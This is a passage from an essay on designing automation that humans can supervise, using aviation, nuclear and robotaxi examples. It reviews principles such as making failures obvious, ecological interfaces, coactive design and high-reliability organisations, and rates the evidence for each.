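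Aviation also comes closest to requiring evidence that the person can do the job, because airline captains have to pass regular proficiency checks. But the checks mostly cover known manoeuvres and faults. They test the pilot rather than the manufacturer's assumptions about what pilots will do, and both of the 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had qualified crews.

Articles 14 and 26 require competence and training, but not a test showing that overseers catch the system's errors. Technical standards could add one, although Gaube and colleagues warn that the legal requirements are hard to turn into something measurable. None of the policies in Green's survey required agencies to test people and algorithms together before using the algorithms. The UN rules for Level 3 cars require the car to check that the driver is available, but not that the driver can take over well.

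## Design principles and the evidence for them

Rules such as Article 14 require systems that people can oversee, but leave makers to work out how to build them. Researchers have proposed design principles for such systems since the 1980s, along with advice for the organisations that run them. Many of the principles began as responses to accidents, and researchers have tested only some of them in experiments.

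### Making failures obvious

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that counteracts the effects of a fault also hides it, because the readings stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate.

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes how the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power over the Pacific in February 1985 while the autopilot compensated. When the autopilot reached its limit, the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

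Norman argues that if the first officer had been flying by hand, they would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the captain would have learned of the problem much earlier. Norman therefore blames poor feedback rather than automation itself.

However, making the information visible may not be enough. In a 1987 case that the captain reported to NASA, an aircraft was losing fuel from one wing. The autopilot kept it level by turning the control wheel in full view of the crew, but nobody noticed the wheel until the flight engineer mentioned that the fuel level was falling in a tank that was not supplying any engine. The captain then saw that the wheel was turned to the right, and the flight engineer saw the leak from a cabin window. When Norman later took part in an informal simulator repeat of the incident, the flight engineer again missed the wheel, although he had read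 the report.

An autopilot could instead announce how hard it is working. Suppose it can turn the wheel by up to 20 degrees, and a growing fault requires one more degree every minute. If it gives a warning at w degrees, the crew have

(20 − w) / 1 minutes

before it reaches its limit. A warning at 5 degrees leaves them 15 minutes, while no warning leaves them none. But if turbulence often requires 5 degrees, most of the warnings will be false, and the designer may have to accept a later one.

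Bainbridge recommended that automation monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements. She also suggested alarms on the alarm system itself, and wiring the most important displays directly to the instruments so that the displays would still work if the computer failed. These measures add equipment, and the alarms also add signals for people to deal with.

*Embodied Supervision* (2024) proposes a control that moves under supervisors' hands so they can feel what the automation is doing. In the fuel leak case, a pilot holding the wheel might have felt it turn. However, supervisors have to keep a hand on the control, which removes some of the convenience of automation.

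Norman wanted automation to give feedback more like the conversation of a good crew, but admitted that nobody knew how to do this without irritating people. Programmers could easily write a check for one known problem, such as a fuel leak, but it was hard to make a machine recognise which other changes were worth reporting. His cases are good evidence that it is dangerous for automation to compensate for a problem without telling the crew, but he did not compare crews with and without the feedback he proposed.

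### Showing how the process works

Designers cannot provide a warning for every fault if nobody can list them all. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, saw this problem in the usual way of designing control rooms. Designers chose a set of events and worked out what information operators would need to diagnose each one. This method could not help operators with an event outside the set.

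Vicente and Rasmussen proposed displaying a process's constraints, the relationships that hold whenever it is working properly. A fault breaks at least one constraint, so an operator can see that something is wrong even if no designer anticipated that fault.

For a water tank, one constraint is

change in volume = (inflow − outflow) × time

If 10 litres a second flow in and 6 flow out, the tank should gain 240 litres in a minute. If it gains only 180, 60 litres are unaccounted for. The operator does not know whether the tank is leaking or a meter is wrong, but knows where to start looking and how large the discrepancy is. The flight engineer noticed the fuel leak in much the same way, because a tank should not empty if nothing is drawing from it.

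An ecological interface displays these constraints at several levels, which Vicente and Rasmussen called an abstraction hierarchy. The table shows their five levels for a tank that supplies heated water.

| Level | What the display covers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the tank is supplying enough water at the right temperature |
| Flows of mass and energy | Whether the water and heat going in match what comes out or stays in the tank |
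| General functions | Pumping, storing and heating |
| Components | The settings and condition of the pump, valves and heater |
| Physical form | What the parts look like and where they are |

An operator moves down the levels to find out how something works and up to find out why it matters. If the heater fails, for example, the operator can check which purpose is at risk and whether another component could serve it.

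The design also supports Rasmussen's three levels of human control. Operators act directly on objects on the screen (skill), each constraint has its own visible cue (rule), and the full hierarchy gives them a model to reason from when no rule fits (knowledge).

In the first experiment, people watched but did not control a simulated system of two water reservoirs. They used one of two displays: one showed only the components and goals, and the other also showed the flows and functions. After 25 to 30 seconds, they had to diagnose what, if anything, was wrong, with no training on the faults. Diagnosis was better with the fuller display, but mainly among people with expert knowledge of the theory. The fuller display therefore seems to help people use knowledge they already have more than it makes up for knowledge they lack.

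A later experiment tested the idea with six crews of licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a boiling water reactor. Ecological displays improved the crews' situation awareness in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, where the crews could not rely on procedures, but not in scenarios that procedures covered. This matches the theory's prediction and comes from experts doing realistic work, though six crews is a small sample.

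Results elsewhere are mixed. According to *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, Anokhin and colleagues found that an ecological display for a nuclear plant reduced errors, reaction time and workload. *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a virtual shadow projected onto the driver's view worked better as a pedestrian warning than a box drawn around the pedestrian.

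But an early ecological display for anaesthetists made performance worse, so following the theory evidently does not guarantee that a display will be easy to read. The review *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* reports that everyone using a conventional monitor recognised a simulated loss of blood, while three people with the new display did not. Eight participants ignored the conventional monitor when they had the new one. The designers, Jungk and colleagues, then removed items that people had rarely looked at and rearranged the rest.

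*Ecological interface design two decades on* (McIlroy and Stanton, 2015) reviewed applications of the theory and found that designers have also interpreted it in different ways. A good result for one ecological display is therefore weak evidence for another. *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) attributed the nuclear industry's slow adoption partly to a shortage of tests in realistic settings.

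Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that designers must understand the constraints before they can display them, and that real sensors are imperfect. A flow meter that reads 0.5 litres a second too high would make 1,800 litres seem to vanish every hour. Understanding the constraints is a more serious problem for systems that learn from data. The physics of a car's brakes is well known, but nobody has comparable laws for what a police officer might do or how a neural network will classify the officer. An ecological display may help a person understand the process that software controls without revealing much about the software.

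### Observable, predictable and directable machines

In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues asked what automation would need to be a "team player". They argued that people who work together must be able to predict one another, redirect one another when priorities change, and maintain common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. The argument was largely an analogy with human teams, but it gave designers a list of abilities to aim for.

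In 2014, Matthew Johnson and colleagues described coactive design, a method they developed from similar ideas. Under this method, a machine should be observable (people can see its condition and progress), predictable (people can anticipate what it will do) and directable (people can change what it does). The same should hold in the other direction, so that the machine can take account of the person.

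The US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. The crew had mistakenly moved the steering to another station while using touchscreens to divide the controls between two stations, and they thought the steering had failed. *Bring Buttons Back* (2026) cites the collision as a warning about touchscreens in critical systems. Physical controls might have made it clearer which station controlled the steering, though the crew's poor training on the system also contributed to the collision.

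The Boeing 737 MAX was hard to direct because MCAS could push the nose down again after the pilots had stopped it. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, describe this as a tug-of-war in which the software's plan conflicted with the pilots' and the system could not detect the conflict. In their own emergency drone system, a person can take direct control with a hand-held radio. They also recommend displays that update continuously, since a static picture may be out of date before the person has understood it.

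Coactive design starts with an interdependence table. The designer breaks a task into steps and considers, for each step, how well the machine can do it alone, how a person could help, and what both would need for that help to work. The table below is an invented example for a robotaxi that has to pass a lane closed by cones.

| Step | What the car can do alone | How a remote agent can help | What the design must provide |
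|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the cones | Usually succeeds | Can spot cones it has missed, but only if already watching | A view of the road and of what the software has detected |
| Decide which lane is closed | Fails with some unusual layouts | Can supply the answer | A clear question and a simple way to indicate a lane |
| Plan a path | Usually succeeds | Can catch a bad plan | The planned path, displayed before the car moves |
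| Steer and brake | Succeeds | Cannot help, because of the delay | Controls on the car that do not depend on the connection |
| Notice workers entering the path | Usually succeeds | Can sometimes warn the car | A command to stop, and an agent who stays until the car is past |

In the first row, the agent could spot the missed cones, but nothing triggers a request for help if the car has not detected them. The designer has to find another way to alert someone, such as a feed of planned roadworks. In the last row, an agent who stays with the car cannot answer the next request. An ordinary list of who does what could easily miss both problems.

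The best-known evidence for coactive design comes from a robotics competition. In 2013 the US defence research agency DARPA had 26 teams guide a simulated robot through disaster tasks over a limited connection. Johnson's team used the method and came first. The result is encouraging, but the team's skill and its other software may also explain it. Research on teaming more generally is also limited by its settings. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous machines, most of which took place in laboratories.

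### Giving people useful work and enough time

People who help choose actions tend to recover better when automation fails, at least in simple laboratory tasks. Keeping them active is therefore a common recommendation, but extra work does not always help. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

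Automation may also help people more with some kinds of problem than with others. In an experiment by Johannsen and Rouse that Bainbridge describes, pilots reported that with the autopilot on they planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more in an emergency with the aircraft itself. Johannsen and Rouse thought that the autopilot had freed the pilots to think. A designer who wants people to reason about a strange fault should perhaps give them less to control by hand, as long as the automation still works and they know what it is doing.

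Handing over early gives people time to build that knowledge. A car approaching the end of its design domain could do this in stages. It could first ask the driver to put the tablet down and look at the road, go on driving for 15 seconds, and return control only once the driver had deliberately taken the wheel. This is easy before a motorway exit, but not when an obstacle appears suddenly. The takeover experiments mostly varied how much warning drivers had, so they support early handovers better than staged ones.

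When time is short, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic. Bainbridge noted that this requires frequent simulator training and a good understanding of the possible failures. If a failure requires more actions than an operator can carry out in time, she recommended automating some of them and leaving the rest to a highly practised operator.

In a later essay about cars, Norman warned that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors become complacent. For situations a system was not built for, the safest design is usually one that lets the machine reach a safe state without a response from a person. This offers protection even if the driver is asleep or the office is overloaded, provided the machine detects the problem and has somewhere safe to stop.

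### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. They looked at US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. Researchers came to call such places high-reliability organisations.

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described five habits that high-reliability organisations shared. Their members treat small failures as possible signs of larger ones and distrust simple explanations. They keep track of what is happening at the front line and prepare to recover from errors they did not prevent. In an emergency, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

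A common illustration is the story of a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. Officers sent the aircraft already in the air to land bases until the crew found the tool, and later commended the sailor in a ceremony. The search obviously disrupted operations, even though the tool might never have caused an accident. Staff will report such mistakes only if they expect managers to accept that disruption.

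An accident described in Norman's paper illustrates why authority should not depend on rank. In 1979 a small airliner was descending too steeply towards an airport on Cape Cod, and its captain did not answer the first officer's warnings. The captain was president of the airline, had recently hired the first officer and rarely answered such calls. The first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated, and the aircraft crashed. In a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be incapacitated, 25 per cent of the aircraft hit the ground. The other pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. If trained pilots hesitate to overrule a silent captain, a junior employee may also hesitate to overrule a machine that managers have called reliable.

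In 2018 Thomas Dietterich argued that when an organisation uses AI for high-risk work, the people and the AI together need to function as a high-reliability organisation. He said the AI should look for anomalies and near misses in its own behaviour, in the human team and in the surroundings. He also advised against deploying AI where the organisation could not be trusted to achieve high reliability. That advice is hard to follow for the many organisations that buy automation because they are short of staff or money. Dietterich argued for it but presented no trial of organisations that had followed it.

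### Room to adapt

David Woods's 2018 theory of graceful extensibility contrasts brittle systems, which fail suddenly when events exceed the limits of their abilities, with gracefully extensible ones, which can stretch further, usually because other people or units lend them some of their capacity. Woods argues that these others must act before a unit has used up its capacity to respond, a point he calls saturation.

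Waymo's backlog in San Francisco is a good example of saturation. In the earlier invented blackout, an office with 70 remote agents needed 107 to keep up. Suppose the company had ten such offices in different regions, each of which normally had 45 agents free. The nine unaffected offices could then offer

9 × 45 = 405 agents

to an office that needs 37 more. The company would not have to hire anyone, but it would need to train agents on other regions' roads and be able to move requests within minutes. The arrangement would fail if something struck every region at once, such as a faulty software update. In that case, the fleet would need to send fewer requests or stop safely.

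Organisations can rehearse this. Varied, unpredictable exercises seem to prepare pilots for surprise better than predictable ones. A company could hold an unannounced drill in which hundreds of simulated cars request help, to find out how long the answers take and whether the other offices help. A drill takes staff time, and one that used the live service could delay answers to real cars.

### Whether success is a good teacher

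The Berkeley researchers who studied high-reliability organisations chose ones with good records and described their habits. Critics can object that less safe organisations might have the same habits, or that the good records might be due to money, training or luck. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without the habits.

A good safety record can hide poor habits for decades. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined the US nuclear weapons command, which appeared highly reliable because it had avoided an accidental nuclear war. Sagan found a series of close calls, which the organisations involved often concealed or explained away instead of learning from them.

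Rare accidents also make any principle hard to test. Suppose that an organisation has one serious accident every 20 years on average, at random. The chance that it has none in t years is

e^(−t/20)

which is still 37 per cent after 20 years and falls to 5 per cent only after 60. An organisation would need 60 years without an accident to establish, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was lower than one in 20 years. Researchers could instead follow 60 similar organisations for a year, but few industries have that many.

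Near misses provide evidence much sooner because they are more common. But reports may increase because staff have become more willing to make them, and a practice that prevents minor incidents may do little to prevent major ones. The voluntary system that received the fuel leak report is valuable mainly for revealing unexpected kinds of failure, and is much less suitable for measuring how often they occur.

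The theory of graceful extensibility explains nothing if we judge whether a system had this quality only by whether it coped. The theory becomes testable if someone measures spare capacity beforehand and uses it to predict which systems will cope. A drill can measure spare capacity for a surge of requests, but it is harder to say what spare capacity would mean for a situation that nobody has imagined.

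These objections weaken the claim that such habits have made organisations safer. They are a weaker reason to avoid the habits, since reporting a near miss takes little effort and the Cape Cod accident shows that people can die when no one speaks up. Expensive measures, such as a permanent reserve of staff, need better evidence.

### Analysing the interaction before deployment

Some recent methods try to find weaknesses in how people and machines interact before anyone uses the system. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) begin with a diagram that gives the person and the machine separate lanes. The analyst marks every point where information passes between them, considers how each exchange could go wrong, and traces the causes of each failure and its effects on the rest of the system.

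To guide the search, they ask whether the machine's output changes when the same input is repeated or when the input changes slightly, whether the machine reports how uncertain it is, and whether its performance falls gradually or abruptly near the edge of its design domain. They also ask whether the person will use the output as the designers intended.

In one hypothetical example, an AI recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If the recommended order keeps changing or takes too long to understand, controllers may learn to ignore it, or they may accept it without understanding it.

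Using two thresholds can make an unstable output steadier. If a light turns green above 50 per cent and red below it, a value that wanders between 48 and 52 will make it flicker. If the light instead turns green at 55 and red at 45, the same value will not change its colour, but the light will also be slower to reflect a real change.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method but do not test whether it finds more problems than an ordinary design review. They acknowledge that a design domain is hard to validate and that a system may not detect when it is near the edge of that domain. Their questions could still expose a weakness, such as an output with no indication of uncertainty, that matters in an unmodelled situation.

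*InSight-R* (2025) quantifies how much flaws in an interface raise the chance of human error. Its table multiplies that chance by 3 when a person must detect a signal that does not stand out from a crowded background, and by 5 when formats, units or symbols are inconsistent. An unclear division of work between the person and the automation multiplies the chance of error in carrying out an action by 9. An operator who would normally get one action in 1,000 wrong would, from that flaw alone, get nine in 1,000 wrong.

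These multipliers can help a designer decide which flaw to fix first, but they are not precise forecasts, because the same flaw could matter much more in one task than in another. The analyst also has to know which tasks people will perform, so the method is of little use for events that nobody has listed.

### Where the principles conflict

A machine that asks for help more often is less likely to act on a mistake, but it can overload the people who answer. In the earlier hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, one request per car per hour kept 25 agents busy. If designers followed Dietterich's advice by having the cars report every anomaly as a question, and each car met five anomalies an hour, the fleet would need 125 agents. Cars could save most anomalies for later review and send a live question only when the answer would change what the car does next. The risk is that a car will save a serious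 anomaly for later when it should have asked about it immediately.

Transparency can conflict with clarity. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), which examined driving systems that fail without warning, suggests that informative displays may help drivers act by improving their understanding. However, an interface that combined two kinds of information reduced their situation awareness. Hiding whatever seems irrelevant is also risky. Bainbridge warned that a display ideal for normal conditions could camouflage abnormal ones. She suggested keeping at least one permanent source of each type of information that operators cannot easily work out from another. She also wondered whether people would learn less about a process if a display was so clear that they hardly had to think.

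Manual practice conflicts with efficiency. Suppose operators run a plant by hand for one hour in each eight-hour shift, and output falls by 4 per cent during that hour. The plant loses 0.5 per cent of its total output, or $1 million a year if it produces $200 million worth of goods annually. The practice pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of a $50 million accident by at least 2 percentage points. The owner can easily measure the lost output but has almost no way to measure the reduction in risk, so the practice is an obvious thing to cut when budgets are tight.

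Bainbridge identified a similar drawback to making a computer's decisions easy to follow. If operators have to check the decisions in detail, the computer must use methods people can follow and a speed they can keep up with, even if it would perform better otherwise. If this reduces performance too much, it may be more honest to say that nobody can check the decisions in detail and to rely on other safeguards.

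Graceful failure has advocates and critics. Larwood and colleagues ask whether a machine's performance falls gradually at the edge of its design domain, while Bainbridge warned that gradual decline makes failure harder to notice. A car satisfies both if it slows down in thickening fog and announces why, but not if it drives on as before while getting slightly worse at detecting cones.

The ratings in the table show how strongly the evidence supports each principle. A sensible principle may have a weak rating because few people have tested it.

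| Principle | Difficulty it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fail obviously and report growing effort | Automation hides a fault until it is too late | Moderate: clear accident cases, few direct comparisons |
| Display the constraints of the process | People must diagnose a fault that nobody foresaw | Moderate: supported by experiments, including one with licensed operators, but some displays made performance worse |
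| Make the machine observable, predictable and directable | People do not know what it is doing or cannot change it | Weak to moderate: accident cases and a competition win |
| Keep people involved in choosing actions | People lose situation awareness and respond poorly to a breakdown | Moderate for simple tasks, disputed for experts |
| Hand over early | People need time to understand the situation | Moderate: many simulator experiments, few on real roads |
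| Hand over in stages | People regain control before they are ready | Weak: plausible, with little direct testing |
| Provide a safe state that needs no human answer | Nobody responds in time | Strong where stopping is harmless, much weaker in live traffic |
| Plan staff and reserves for simultaneous requests | One event overloads everyone who could help | Moderate: sound arithmetic and a real failure, but little public data |
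| Rehearse surprise | Practised responses do not fit | Weak to moderate: small experiments on pilots |
| Report near misses | Accidents are too rare to learn from | Moderate for finding hazards, weak for reducing accidents |
| Defer to expertise over rank | People who notice a problem stay silent | Weak to moderate: case studies and a simulator study |
| Analyse interactions before deployment | Designers overlook how people will use the output | Weak: worked examples, little validation |
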